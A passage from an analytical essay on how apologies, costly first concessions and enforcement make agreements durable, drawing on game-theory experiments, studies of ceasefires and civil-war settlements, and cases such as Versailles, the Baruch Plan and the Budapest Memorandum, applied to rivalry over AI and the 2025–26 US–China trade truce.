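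A patient partner can still be exploited. In the basic table, a side that defects every other round would average 4 against a partner who retaliates only after two defections in a row. In the experiment, the best exploitative strategy would have beaten the best cooperative one by 0.2 per cent when the benefit was largest and by about 5 per cent when the benefit was twice the cost, but nobody seemed to use it. States have more time than the participants did to look for such weaknesses, and more to gain from exploiting them.

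The players also knew exactly how often accidents happened. Parties to an AI agreement would have to estimate this, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own accident rate. A few players said they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partner would blame the computer. An agreement could make this harder by requiring each side to report its own incidents promptly and treating any concealed incident as deliberate.

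### When an apology is worth accepting

An apology lets the injured side tell accidents from deliberate breaches, provided that apologising requires a substantial sacrifice from an opportunist. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, simulated a population of 100 players who could agree before a repeated game to cooperate throughout it. Arranging the agreement reduced payoffs, and a player who broke it owed the other compensation. Players also defected by accident, on up to one in ten moves in some simulations.

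In the first version of the game, which had no apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements and kept them. Once an agreement broke down, they defected for the rest of the game. The threat of revenge increased cooperation overall, but a single accident could destroy a good agreement. In a second version, a player who had defected could keep the agreement going by paying the partner a smaller sum as an apology.

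Apologising worked best when the payment it required was larger than the cost of cooperating but smaller than the compensation for breaking the agreement. If the payment was too small, players who signed agreements and then always defected and apologised took over, because this cost them less than cooperating. Apologies that required no payment changed little. If the payment was far too large, revenge became the better strategy again. Players also did badly if they demanded larger apologies than they were prepared to make themselves.

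In the basic table, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperative partner, so an offender would have to give up more than 2 for an apology to be convincing. In the one-round penance described earlier, the offender gives up 3. If the offender's wealth is growing fast, the size of the apology should rise with what the offender could have gained by cheating.

*When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which reviews models of guilt and apology, notes that an apology can also work if it is hard to fake. After an unauthorised intrusion, the owner of the system responsible could let the victim's engineers examine the complete logs and watch the repair. This would be difficult for a guilty party but might be little trouble for an innocent one. Such procedures are easier to agree on before they are needed. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, which summarises related simulations, reports that players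 rarely apologise if they have made no prior commitment to each other, especially when an apology requires a large sacrifice.

### Making the first concession

Forgiveness and apology can repair an existing agreement, but rivals who don't yet trust each other first have to reach one, and one side may have to make a concession before getting anything in return. In 1962, during the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for this called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side responds, and makes it easy to check. It invites the rival to do something similar without specifying what. If the rival does, the first side makes a larger concession next. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds in proportion and then tries again. Throughout, it keeps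 enough strength to defend itself.

Osgood wanted the early steps to be small enough to be safe. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks what a rival can learn from such steps. If an exploitative government would make the same concession to put its rival off guard, the rival learns nothing from it. The rival learns something only if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to risk making the concession for the sake of cooperation. Kydd applies this idea to the series of concessions Mikhail Gorbachev made to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

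Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's model into a two-round experiment. A restrained player earns $1 from mutual cooperation and $0.67 from exploiting a partner. For an exploitative player, those two payoffs are reversed. Both types earn $0.33 from mutual defection and nothing when their partner exploits them. The first round multiplies these payoffs by a number that sets its stakes.

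An exploitative player that cooperates in the first round gives up $0.33 times the stakes, but it may trick a restrained partner into cooperating in the second round, which is worth an extra $0.67. If the partner is restrained with probability *t*, pretending to be restrained is worthwhile when the stakes are below 2*t*. When *t* is less than one-half, a restrained player will risk cooperating only if the stakes are below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). When the stakes are between these two limits, only restrained players cooperate in the first round.

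| Chance that the other side is restrained | First-round stakes at which only restrained players cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.67 to 2 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.10 to 0.11 |

In theory, then, a suitable first concession exists however deep the distrust, but the range of suitable concessions becomes very narrow as distrust grows. A government that thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that its rival is restrained would have to judge the stakes almost perfectly, and both governments would have to judge them the same way.

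Yoder and Haynes's experiment supports Kydd's reasoning but not his optimism. They ran the game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and told each pair how likely each player was to be restrained. As stakes rose from 0.2 to 2, the share of first-round cooperators who were restrained rose from under 60 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Pairs of restrained players were most likely to reach cooperation when the stakes were moderate. But initial distrust reduced cooperation more than the model predicts. When the chance of meeting a restrained partner was only 1 in 3, these pairs still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at moderate stakes.

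Offensive realists, who believe that states must assume the worst about one another, object that restraint makes a state easier to exploit. A rival may also take a concession as a sign of weakness and demand another. The experiment can't settle this, because its players couldn't make demands. The danger is greatest when the concession shifts power, as when a trailing state closes the data centres that give it leverage. A side that gives up something it can restore, or something that matters less to future bargaining, can still refuse the next demand.

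The stronger party is usually the better one to go first, because it can survive a rival's bad faith. But its concession has to be one that would leave an exploitative leader worse off. Giving a rival free access to an old model would prove little, because a leader with aggressive plans could easily do the same. If the stronger party had secretly gained access to the rival's networks, showing the rival how it got in and closing off that access would be more convincing, because an aggressive leader would want to keep it.

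Even a well-chosen concession may fail to persuade the people who most need persuading. *Price of Peace* (2020) used two survey experiments on Americans' views of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Reassuring gestures that required a sacrifice had the most effect on people who needed reassurance least, so opinion became more divided. A concession may therefore strengthen the moderates in a rival government while leaving its hardliners as suspicious as before, and its effect will depend on which group decides policy.

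### Language models in repeated games

Governments and companies may come to rely on language models for advice about breaches, or let them respond automatically. The models have been more forgiving in some experiments than in others. In an early study of repeated games, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 refused to cooperate again after a partner's first defection, as in the grim trigger strategy. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites that study among others as evidence that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for language models as for people.

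Later experiments found more variety. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models from several companies in evolutionary tournaments. Anthropic's Claude most readily resumed cooperation after a defection. OpenAI's models cooperated heavily even when hostile opponents exploited them, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) matched models against classical strategies and found that the models combined retaliation with generosity. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between developers and between generations of models, so a finding about one model may not apply to its successor.

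How forgiving a model appears also depends on the game's payoffs and instructions. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) pays 4 points instead of 5 for exploiting a partner and keeps the other payoffs of the basic table. By Nowak and Sigmund's formula, that raises the safe rate of forgiveness from one-third to two-thirds, so a model that forgave half of all defections would be too soft under the basic payoffs and stricter than necessary under the new ones. *Modeling Human Behavior* also tells each model that it is a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* warns that a prompt describing defection as a great strategy would probably distort the results.

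A state or company would write the model's instructions and could tell the same model to be strict or lenient. It would also decide what evidence the model is given. In these games, by contrast, models are told exactly what the other player did and can lose only points. After a suspected cyberattack, the harder question is often whether the rival defected at all. Officials could also ignore the model's answer if they disliked it.

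## Do settlements between winners and losers last?

When an agreement fails, governments that have just ended a war risk another one, a much greater loss than the points at stake in an experiment. Political scientists have collected enough cases to study which settlements last. Most use survival analysis, a method medical researchers commonly use to see how a treatment affects how long patients survive (Caplan, 2017, *Why Peace endures*). Political scientists use it to follow each ceasefire until the same sides fight again or the data end, and to estimate the yearly risk that a surviving peace will fail. Small differences in that risk add up. If 5 per cent of surviving ceasefires fail each year, 60 per cent last ten years, compared with 78 per cent if the yearly rate is 2.5 per cent.

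The statistics have a large limitation as evidence about commitment, because they record whether fighting resumed, not whether the winner kept its promises. If the winner breaks every clause of a treaty but the loser is too weak to fight, the case still counts as peace in the data.

### Do stronger terms make peace last longer?

In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) examined about fifty ceasefires that ended wars between states after 1946. She argues that good terms can change what each side gains by attacking, reduce uncertainty about intentions and control accidents. For instance, a demilitarised zone makes a surprise attack slower and easier to see, and a joint commission lets both sides discuss a shooting incident before they respond. Ceasefires with stronger terms lasted longer, even after she allowed for the decisiveness of the victory, the damage done by the war and the strength of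 the two sides. The terms that mattered included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions.

Fifty cases is a small sample, and strong terms tend to appear together, so it is hard to tell which of them made the peace last. Fortna herself raises the more basic objection that agreements may only reflect how likely war was anyway. Two sides that are tired of fighting may sign detailed terms because they already mean to keep the peace. The bias can also make agreements look less effective than they are, if diplomats put most effort into the ceasefires that look most likely to collapse.

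Suppose there are 200 ceasefires, 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. With weak terms, 20 per cent of the easy cases and 60 per cent of the hard ones fail. The table shows what a researcher who compared only failure rates would see in two imaginary worlds.

| True effect of strong terms | Which cases get them | Failures with strong terms | Failures with weak terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cut failures to 10% (easy) and 40% (hard) | 80 hard, 20 easy | 34% | 28% |
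| None | 20 hard, 80 easy | 28% | 52% |

Helpful terms can look harmful if states adopt them mostly where peace is hardest to keep, and useless terms can look valuable if states adopt them mostly where peace would have lasted anyway. Fortna's findings in *Peace Time* (2004) are closer to the first case, since she finds that states invest more in peacekeeping arrangements in the hardest cases. If so, a simple comparison understates what the terms achieve. Researchers can correct only for what they can measure, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a defeated government wants revenge.

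Later work on a longer period first contradicted Fortna and then supported her. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter's *Ensuring Peace* (2008) extended her data to cover ceasefires between states from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Chiba's *Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?* (2015) covered the same years and found that stronger agreements do stabilise peace. Unlike the 2008 study, it estimated the strength of the agreement and the length of the peace together, to deal with the selection problem, and let the effect of the terms change over time.

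Chiba explains the second change by arguing that terms have little effect just after a war, when both sides roughly agree about who would win the next one. Later events disturb that agreement, and the terms begin to matter. For example, if the yearly risk of war were 10 per cent and strong terms halved it from the third year on, 81 per cent of ceasefires would survive the first two years with or without strong terms. After ten years, 54 per cent would survive with them and 35 per cent without. An analysis that assumes a constant effect could easily miss this delayed effect. Chiba's method deals more directly with selection than a simple comparison can, so his result deserves some extra weight, but it depends too much on the statistical model to be very secure.

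### When the terms no longer fit the balance of power

Strong terms may not help much if one side comes to think it would do better by fighting again. Werner and Yuen (2005) argue in *Making and Keeping Peace* that getting the terms right and keeping them right may matter more than any rewards or penalties attached to them. Their argument is close to Powell's theory of shifting power, but applied to the period after a war.

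Werner and Yuen test the idea indirectly. If one side won most of the battles, both sides should know roughly what another war would bring, and a settlement can reflect that. Ceasefires after such wars were more likely to last than those after wars with mixed results. Ceasefires brought about by outside pressure, which Werner and Yuen call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. An outsider that stops a war early may leave one side believing that it was about to win. Werner had also found in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) that peace was more likely to break down if the two sides' relative power changed after the war.

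These tests have two problems: battles are only a rough guide to what each government believes, and outsiders may choose to intervene in the wars that are hardest to settle. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, tried to address the second problem by comparing ceasefires that were as alike as possible except for the pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown and economic pressure had no long-run effect, but military pressure was associated with longer peace. A likely reason is that an outsider that has already used or risked force to stop a war has shown, in a way that diplomacy alone doesn't, that it cares enough to stop the next one.

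### Terms that the winner dictates

In an imposed settlement, one side alone decides how things will stand after the conflict, even if the other side signs. In *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict* (2003), Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush found that peace lasted longer after imposed settlements than after negotiated ones or no settlement at all. They studied disputes between states from 1816 to 1992 in which at least one side threatened, displayed or used force.

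They argue that an imposed settlement leaves the winner content, so peace depends only on deterring the loser. A negotiated compromise may leave both sides wanting more, in which case each must deter the other. Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, later separated the terms of a settlement from who had won, and imposed settlements were again associated with longer peace. They also note that recurrence matters because later disputes between the same two states tend to be more severe than earlier ones.

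A winner strong enough to dictate terms is usually also strong enough to deter the loser, so its power may explain both the imposed settlement and the long peace. Most of these disputes also fell short of war. A settlement that prevents a naval confrontation over fishing rights may be a poor guide to one that has to protect a state's existence.

The most extreme term a winner can impose is a new government. Lo and colleagues found that peace lasted longer when the winner changed the loser's regime. The effect faded with time if the winner installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. These results may depend heavily on a few famous cases. An essay published by E-International Relations illustrates the finding with Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945. Such data can count a single defeat on that scale several times, once for each pair of enemies.

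Imposing a government also gives the loser no assurance about how the winner will act, which is what worries a weaker party. It only assures the winner that the loser won't attack.

### Guarantees and victories in civil wars

Civil wars are harder to settle than wars between states. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, notes that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. She studied 41 civil wars from that period. The enemies held formal peace talks in 17 of them and drafted at least a ceasefire in 94 per cent of those cases. They could often agree on terms, then, but had difficulty carrying them out. Talks always succeeded if an outside power agreed to enforce the result, whatever the two sides' aims or ideologies, and usually failed if none did.

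According to Walter, the decisive difference between wars among states and civil wars is what each side keeps after it signs a settlement. Two states can withdraw behind their own borders and keep their own armies. If one cheats, the other may be no worse off than before, and may even have used the pause to resupply. To settle a civil war, both sides have to merge into one state with one army, so each must give up the forces it would need to punish a breach or survive an attack.

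A group that disarms in stages still eventually reaches a point where it can no longer defend itself, and its enemy can wait for that moment. Walter adds that even a plan that is 95 per cent safe might frighten a group that faces annihilation if the plan fails. New institutions reassure nobody at first because former enemies staff them.

An outside guarantee works only if it is credible. Walter argues that the guarantor needs its own reason to keep the promise, such as an alliance or old colonial ties, and enough force to punish whichever side cheats. It should also show its resolve in advance, for example by stationing troops where an attack would have to pass through them. In Sudan, the Anya Nya rebels put off signing the 1972 peace agreement until Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally guaranteed their safety. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, refused to start demobilising until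 a United Nations force of 12,000 had arrived.

Outside powers choose which agreements to guarantee, and may prefer those that look likely to succeed. With only about eight negotiated endings among the 41 wars, this is hard to rule out. However, Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild reached a similar conclusion about guarantees. In Caplan's summary, they found that the most durable settlements followed long wars, came after a democratic regime, gave threatened groups territorial autonomy and had outside security guarantees. Caplan adds that scholars do not agree on what makes peace last.

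Monica Duffy Toft offers a rival explanation in *Peace through Security*, which counts 117 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 2000. In 81 of them, or 69 per cent, one side won outright. Negotiated settlements ended 24, and the other 12 stopped at a ceasefire or stalemate. Wars that ended in negotiated settlements were much more likely to start again than those that ended in victory, and victories by rebels were especially stable. Toft argues that negotiators are good at offering former enemies benefits, such as seats in government, but bad at threatening harm to anyone who returns to war. A winning army can make that threat, and victorious rebels can usually offer some benefits as well.

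The failure rate is based on only 24 negotiated settlements, so each additional relapse raises it by about four percentage points. Sixteen of the settlements date from the 1990s, so researchers had less time to see whether they lasted. Many of these wars stopped because the superpowers had cut off arms supplies or because outsiders intervened. Wars that end in talks may also be the ones that neither side could win, which would make them more likely to restart regardless of the terms. Victory can prevent another war by destroying the group that would fight it, and most of the civil wars Walter describes ended when the losing side surrendered, fled or was exterminated.

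Andrew Mack, writing for the blog *Political Violence at a Glance*, defends negotiated settlements. Renewed violence followed 32 per cent of peace agreements made between 1950 and 2004. He argues that critics should not group these agreements with ceasefires, which fail more often because they leave the dispute unresolved. The Kroc Institute's *New Book Examines Conditions for Lasting Peace* describes work by Peter Wallensteen, who judged outcomes since the Cold War by the quality of the peace. He looked for respect for human dignity, physical security for everyone and enough time for life to become predictable. By that standard, negotiated settlements did better than victories.

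### How much of the disagreement is about measurement?

| Study | Cases | Failure means | What went with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortna | About fifty interstate ceasefires since 1946 | War resumes | Stronger terms |
| Lo and colleagues | Interstate ceasefires, 1914–2001 | War resumes | Imposed change of regime; terms had almost no effect |
| Chiba | Postwar peace, 1914–2001 | War resumes | Stronger terms, after a delay |
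| Werner and Yuen | Interstate ceasefires | The ceasefire breaks down | Consistent battle results; no outside pressure |
| Senese and Quackenbush | Militarised disputes, 1816–1992 | A new threat, display or use of force | Imposed terms |
| Walter | 41 civil wars, 1940–1990 | The enemies reach no settlement, or it collapses | Outside enforcement |
| Toft | 117 civil wars, 1940–2000 | War resumes | Outright victory |

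Toft and Wallensteen can both be right, because a victor's peace may be long and also brutal. Walter studies why enemies who have started talking fail to end their war, while Toft compares wars after they have ended. Their remedies are more similar than their conclusions suggest, because an outside guarantor supplies the threat of harm that Toft finds missing from negotiated settlements.

Fortna disagrees with Lo and colleagues about strong terms. Both measure when war resumes between states, so a difference in measurement can't explain the disagreement. Lo and colleagues cover a longer period, which includes the two world wars and the regime changes that followed them. But Chiba also covers that longer period and agrees with Fortna, which suggests that the statistical treatment of hard cases explains at least part of the disagreement.

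These results offer a weaker party less reassurance than they seem to. In most of the stable settlements, a guarantor or the victor could punish a breach. When the victor is the enforcer, the threat of punishment does not stop the victor from breaking the settlement.

### Germany after 1919 and after 1945

Germany stopped fighting in November 1918 after the Allies agreed, with two reservations, to make peace on the basis of President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points. Under the armistice it handed over 5,000 guns, 25,000 machine guns and 1,700 aircraft and sent most of its modern warships into internment. The Allies presented their terms the following May, when Germany could no longer resume the war, and kept up their naval blockade until July. Germany lost its colonies and about a tenth of its population, and had to limit its army to 100,000 men and agree to pay reparations. Many Germans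 thought the Allies had broken the agreement under which Germany had stopped fighting.

In the Treaty of Versailles, the winners presented German disarmament as the start of a general limitation of armaments by all nations, but they did not keep this promise. Hitler used this as his grievance when he took Germany out of the international disarmament conference in 1933. He would certainly have rearmed anyway, but the broken promise made it harder for other governments to object.

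The terms of the Treaty of Versailles included several features that Fortna associates with lasting peace. The Rhineland, on Germany's border with France, became a demilitarised zone, and an Allied commission inspected German disarmament until 1927. But no one was willing to enforce the terms for long. The United States Senate rejected the treaty, and the joint American and British promise to defend France also lapsed. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr industrial region in 1923 over missed reparations, without British support. The last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. Germany still had more than 60 million people and some of the strongest industry in Europe, so the terms matched its real power less and less. Nobody stopped Hitler when he brought back conscription in 1935 or when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936.

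The winners of 1945 did much more to secure their settlement. They destroyed the German government, occupied the whole country and divided it. In the west, the United States helped rebuild the economy and drew the new Federal Republic into institutions that limited American as well as West German freedom of action. West Germany placed its coal and steel under a shared European authority, promised not to make nuclear weapons and joined NATO in 1955, and American troops stayed for decades.

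The American political scientist John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), sees the western settlement as a bargain that served the winner. A state that has just won a great war has more power than it will have later. It can dominate the others, but then it has to keep policing them, or it can go home and lose its influence. Ikenberry argues that it can also set up institutions that give weaker states a voice and limit its own power. The weaker states then have less reason to fear domination or abandonment, and the winner gets rules that favour it and may survive its decline. The institutions become hard to leave as governments and companies build their plans around them. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this, because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them.

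Realists such as John Mearsheimer, who explain international politics mainly by power, reply that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. On that view, West Germany behaved well because foreign armies occupied it and then defended it against the Soviet Union, and the United States was generous because it needed allies. The United States also abandoned limits on its power when they became expensive. It had promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price, but President Nixon stopped doing so in 1971 without consulting them.

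East Germany is a useful comparison because it had lost the same war. The Soviet Union took large reparations, installed a government and crushed an uprising in 1953. Peace with the Soviet Union lasted there too, so occupation was enough to prevent another war. But the East German regime collapsed within months once it became clear in 1989 that Soviet troops would not save it, while West Germany stayed in NATO after the common enemy had disappeared. This fits the finding that the effect of installing a puppet fades. It also gives Ikenberry's argument some support, because occupation and the Soviet threat can't easily explain the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of institutions, because West Germans had also become rich and had chosen their own governments for forty years.

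Ikenberry's bargain depends on the winner expecting to grow weaker. A government that believed its advantage was permanent would have less reason to trade power now for rules that favor it later.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it considered giving them up. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and have plants of their own.

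Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban the weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and arrange to check compliance later.

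Each plan required the other side to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and open its industry to inspectors, which would also have revealed targets for American bombers. If Washington had then found reasons to delay, Moscow could have done little about it. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their only means of countering the Soviet army in Europe before any inspector could look for a secret Soviet programme. Even full American compliance would have left the two sides unequal, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. The United Nations commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

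Better sequencing might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Soviet spies had already supplied much of what his scientists needed. He had little reason to accept inspection in exchange for a distant promise when he expected to have his own weapon within a few years. American officials thought he would need longer, and in July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still put the most likely date in mid-1953. A state or lab that overestimates its lead will tend to offer its rivals too little and make the offer too late.

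The United States also broke a promise to its closest partner, though without any hostile plan. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both governments agreed to end it. Most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with any other country. Britain had contributed scientists and early research, but it couldn't force the United States to keep the agreement. It built its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained close cooperation only in 1958, after it had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

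The United States never attacked the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, although some Americans called for preventive war. This is sometimes cited as proof that a dominant state can restrain itself, but it is weak evidence about how a state would behave if its rival could not retaliate. The United States had only about ten bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe.

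### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen heavy bombers. In January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a statement in which Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads. On December 5 of that year, the three countries and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and to seek action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

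Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. When Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum provides for, Russia did not attend. Russian officials have claimed that their only obligation was to refrain from nuclear attack, but the text contradicts this. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council. Britain and the United States had deliberately offered "assurances" rather than guarantees, because a guarantee would have suggested a duty to defend Ukraine. The memorandum didn't require the large amounts of military aid they later sent. It fell short of Walter's standards because no signatory had promised to use force on Ukraine's behalf or stationed troops there to defend it.

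The rest of the bargain went much better. Under the January agreement, Russia was to deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium over ten months, while Ukraine shipped its first 200 warheads. The United States paid for much of the dismantling. These exchanges had set dates and quantities, and each side could stop if the other did. The promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no end date, and once the warheads were gone, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. The promise held for about twenty years, long enough to count as a success in many studies of how long peace lasts.

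People still argue about how much Ukraine gave up. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads. The missiles were built to reach North America, and many were ill-suited to targets in nearby parts of Russia. If Ukraine had tried to take control of the weapons, it might have provoked Russia to attack before it succeeded, and it would have lost Western support while its economy was collapsing. But factories in Ukraine had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems, so its engineers knew a great deal about them, and the bombers' cruise missiles might have been easier to adapt. Mariana Budjeryn, who used Ukrainian archives for *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), treats independent control as probably achievable with time and money, but with political consequences that Ukraine's leaders were unwilling to accept.

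Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons because no promise would protect it from Russia. Russia's invasion made his forecast look right, although we can't know from it whether Ukraine would have survived the years needed to build a working deterrent. Even without the launch codes, the weapons were useful for bargaining because the United States badly wanted them gone. Ukraine traded them for fuel, money and a promise, and could collect everything except the promise at once.

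### What a party that loses an AI contest would keep

A state that falls behind in AI still has its territory, its population and any nuclear weapons it had before. In this respect it is more like the Soviet Union in 1946 than a rebel group giving up its weapons. It can refuse inspection, keep working and catch up, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Germany's recovery after 1919 is also a warning to the leading side that terms set when a rival is weakest may not suit that rival ten years later.

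A trailing state that hands over its chips and lets its research teams disperse puts itself in a position much closer to that of Walter's disarmed groups, or of Ukraine after 1996. Walter's solution would be a guarantor stronger than either side. States can't count on finding one, particularly if AI makes the leader much more powerful than everyone else. The leader's allies may also be reluctant to act against it.

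Courts can guarantee a settlement between companies, but a company that loses has no territory or citizens to rebuild with. Its engineers can leave for the winner within a few months, and its investors may prefer to sell. A lab that closes its research division may be beyond repair within a year, whereas Germany was still a major industrial country twenty years after the 1918 armistice.

AI systems are also harder to count than warheads. Ukraine shipped its warheads to Russia, where people could count them. A trained model is a file, and a state that claimed to have deleted it could keep a copy. The possibility of a hidden copy gives the weaker party some protection if the stronger one breaks the agreement, but it also gives the stronger party reason to doubt that the weaker one gave up what it promised, and to demand inspections as intrusive as those Stalin refused.

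We can't learn from these statistics how a winner behaves once nobody can threaten it, because the winners in these studies almost always faced other powerful states. Werner and Yuen's results apply more readily to a contest that stays close. Battles can reveal two armies' relative strength, which may then change slowly for years. But the best AI model has usually held its place for only weeks, so terms that match the balance of power at signing could be out of date before either side has finished carrying them out.

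## How have truces and settlements in AI disputes held so far?

Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 show how agreements over AI hold up while the parties' relative power is still changing. The United States and China have suspended parts of a trade war over chips, minerals and tariffs. Anthropic and the Pentagon are fighting over what the military may do with the company's models. OpenAI has promised to match one rival's safety commitment and has moved to stop supplying a company that another rival bought. None of these disputes is finished, and no party has a decisive strategic advantage, since the weaker side in each can still retaliate.

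### What the United States and China suspended

The United States controls access to the most advanced AI chips and is a large market for Chinese goods. China dominates the supply of several minerals that American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In 2025 it produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

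Both sides had used this leverage before agreeing a truce. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. President Trump's tariffs set off another round of retaliation in 2025, and American duties reached 145 per cent at one point. China put export controls on seven rare earth elements in April and broadened its restrictions in October, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In late September the US Commerce Department had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended American export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms.

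Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. From November 10, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and kept a further tariff at 10 per cent for a year, according to EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025). It also suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for a pause in China's rare-earth restrictions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

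The two governments described the bargain differently. The White House (2025), in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed export controls on critical minerals. China suspended some controls but kept others. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that exporters still need licences and that China still forbids sales to American military users. If China issues licences slowly, Washington sees a broken promise, while Beijing can reply that it never offered to abolish licensing.

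In November 2026 the United States and China both extended their suspensions. The table takes the American measures from the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and the Chinese measures from VOA, The Straits Times and Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

| Side | What it has suspended | Until |
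|---|---|---|
| United States | The Affiliates Rule | January 10, 2027 |
| United States | Measures against China's maritime industry | Extended in November 2026 |
| China | Additional rare-earth controls | January 10, 2027 |
| China | The ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and stricter checks on graphite | January 27, 2027 |
| China | Additional tariffs, port fees and restrictions on 27 American companies and other entities | Two months from November 2026 |

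China's suspension of its mineral ban ends 17 days after the truce does. If the truce lapses in January, China will have time to see what Washington does before deciding whether to restore the ban.

### From Busan to Shenzhen

The truce faced its first test in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed on China and dozens of other economies. The ruling immediately removed much of his leverage, but China stayed in the truce. Its exporters now faced lower tariffs without Beijing having broken any promise, and leaving would have risked new restrictions on chips, which did not depend on the tariffs.

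The administration then rebuilt its tariffs under a different law, announcing duties of 12.5 per cent in July and proposing 20 per cent in November. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the November proposal would bring the average rate on Chinese goods to about 31 per cent, close to the level before the ruling (Business Standard, *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*).

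When Trump visited Beijing in May, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up boards to discuss trade and investment. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared their announcements and found that neither confirmed the truce would continue past November. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the boards a management device rather than a strategic settlement. The trade board appears to cover only goods that neither side considers sensitive, which leaves out advanced chips, AI, export controls and Taiwan.

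Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Jinping Summit* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the truce would now run to January 10, 2027. According to the White House account in Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, the two sides also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and China committed to import at least 10 million tons of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028.

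Both sides carried out their parts of the extension within days of each other. The Commerce Department issued its rule on November 5, officials from both countries spoke by video the next day, and China announced its own extensions on November 9, a day before the original truce would have expired.

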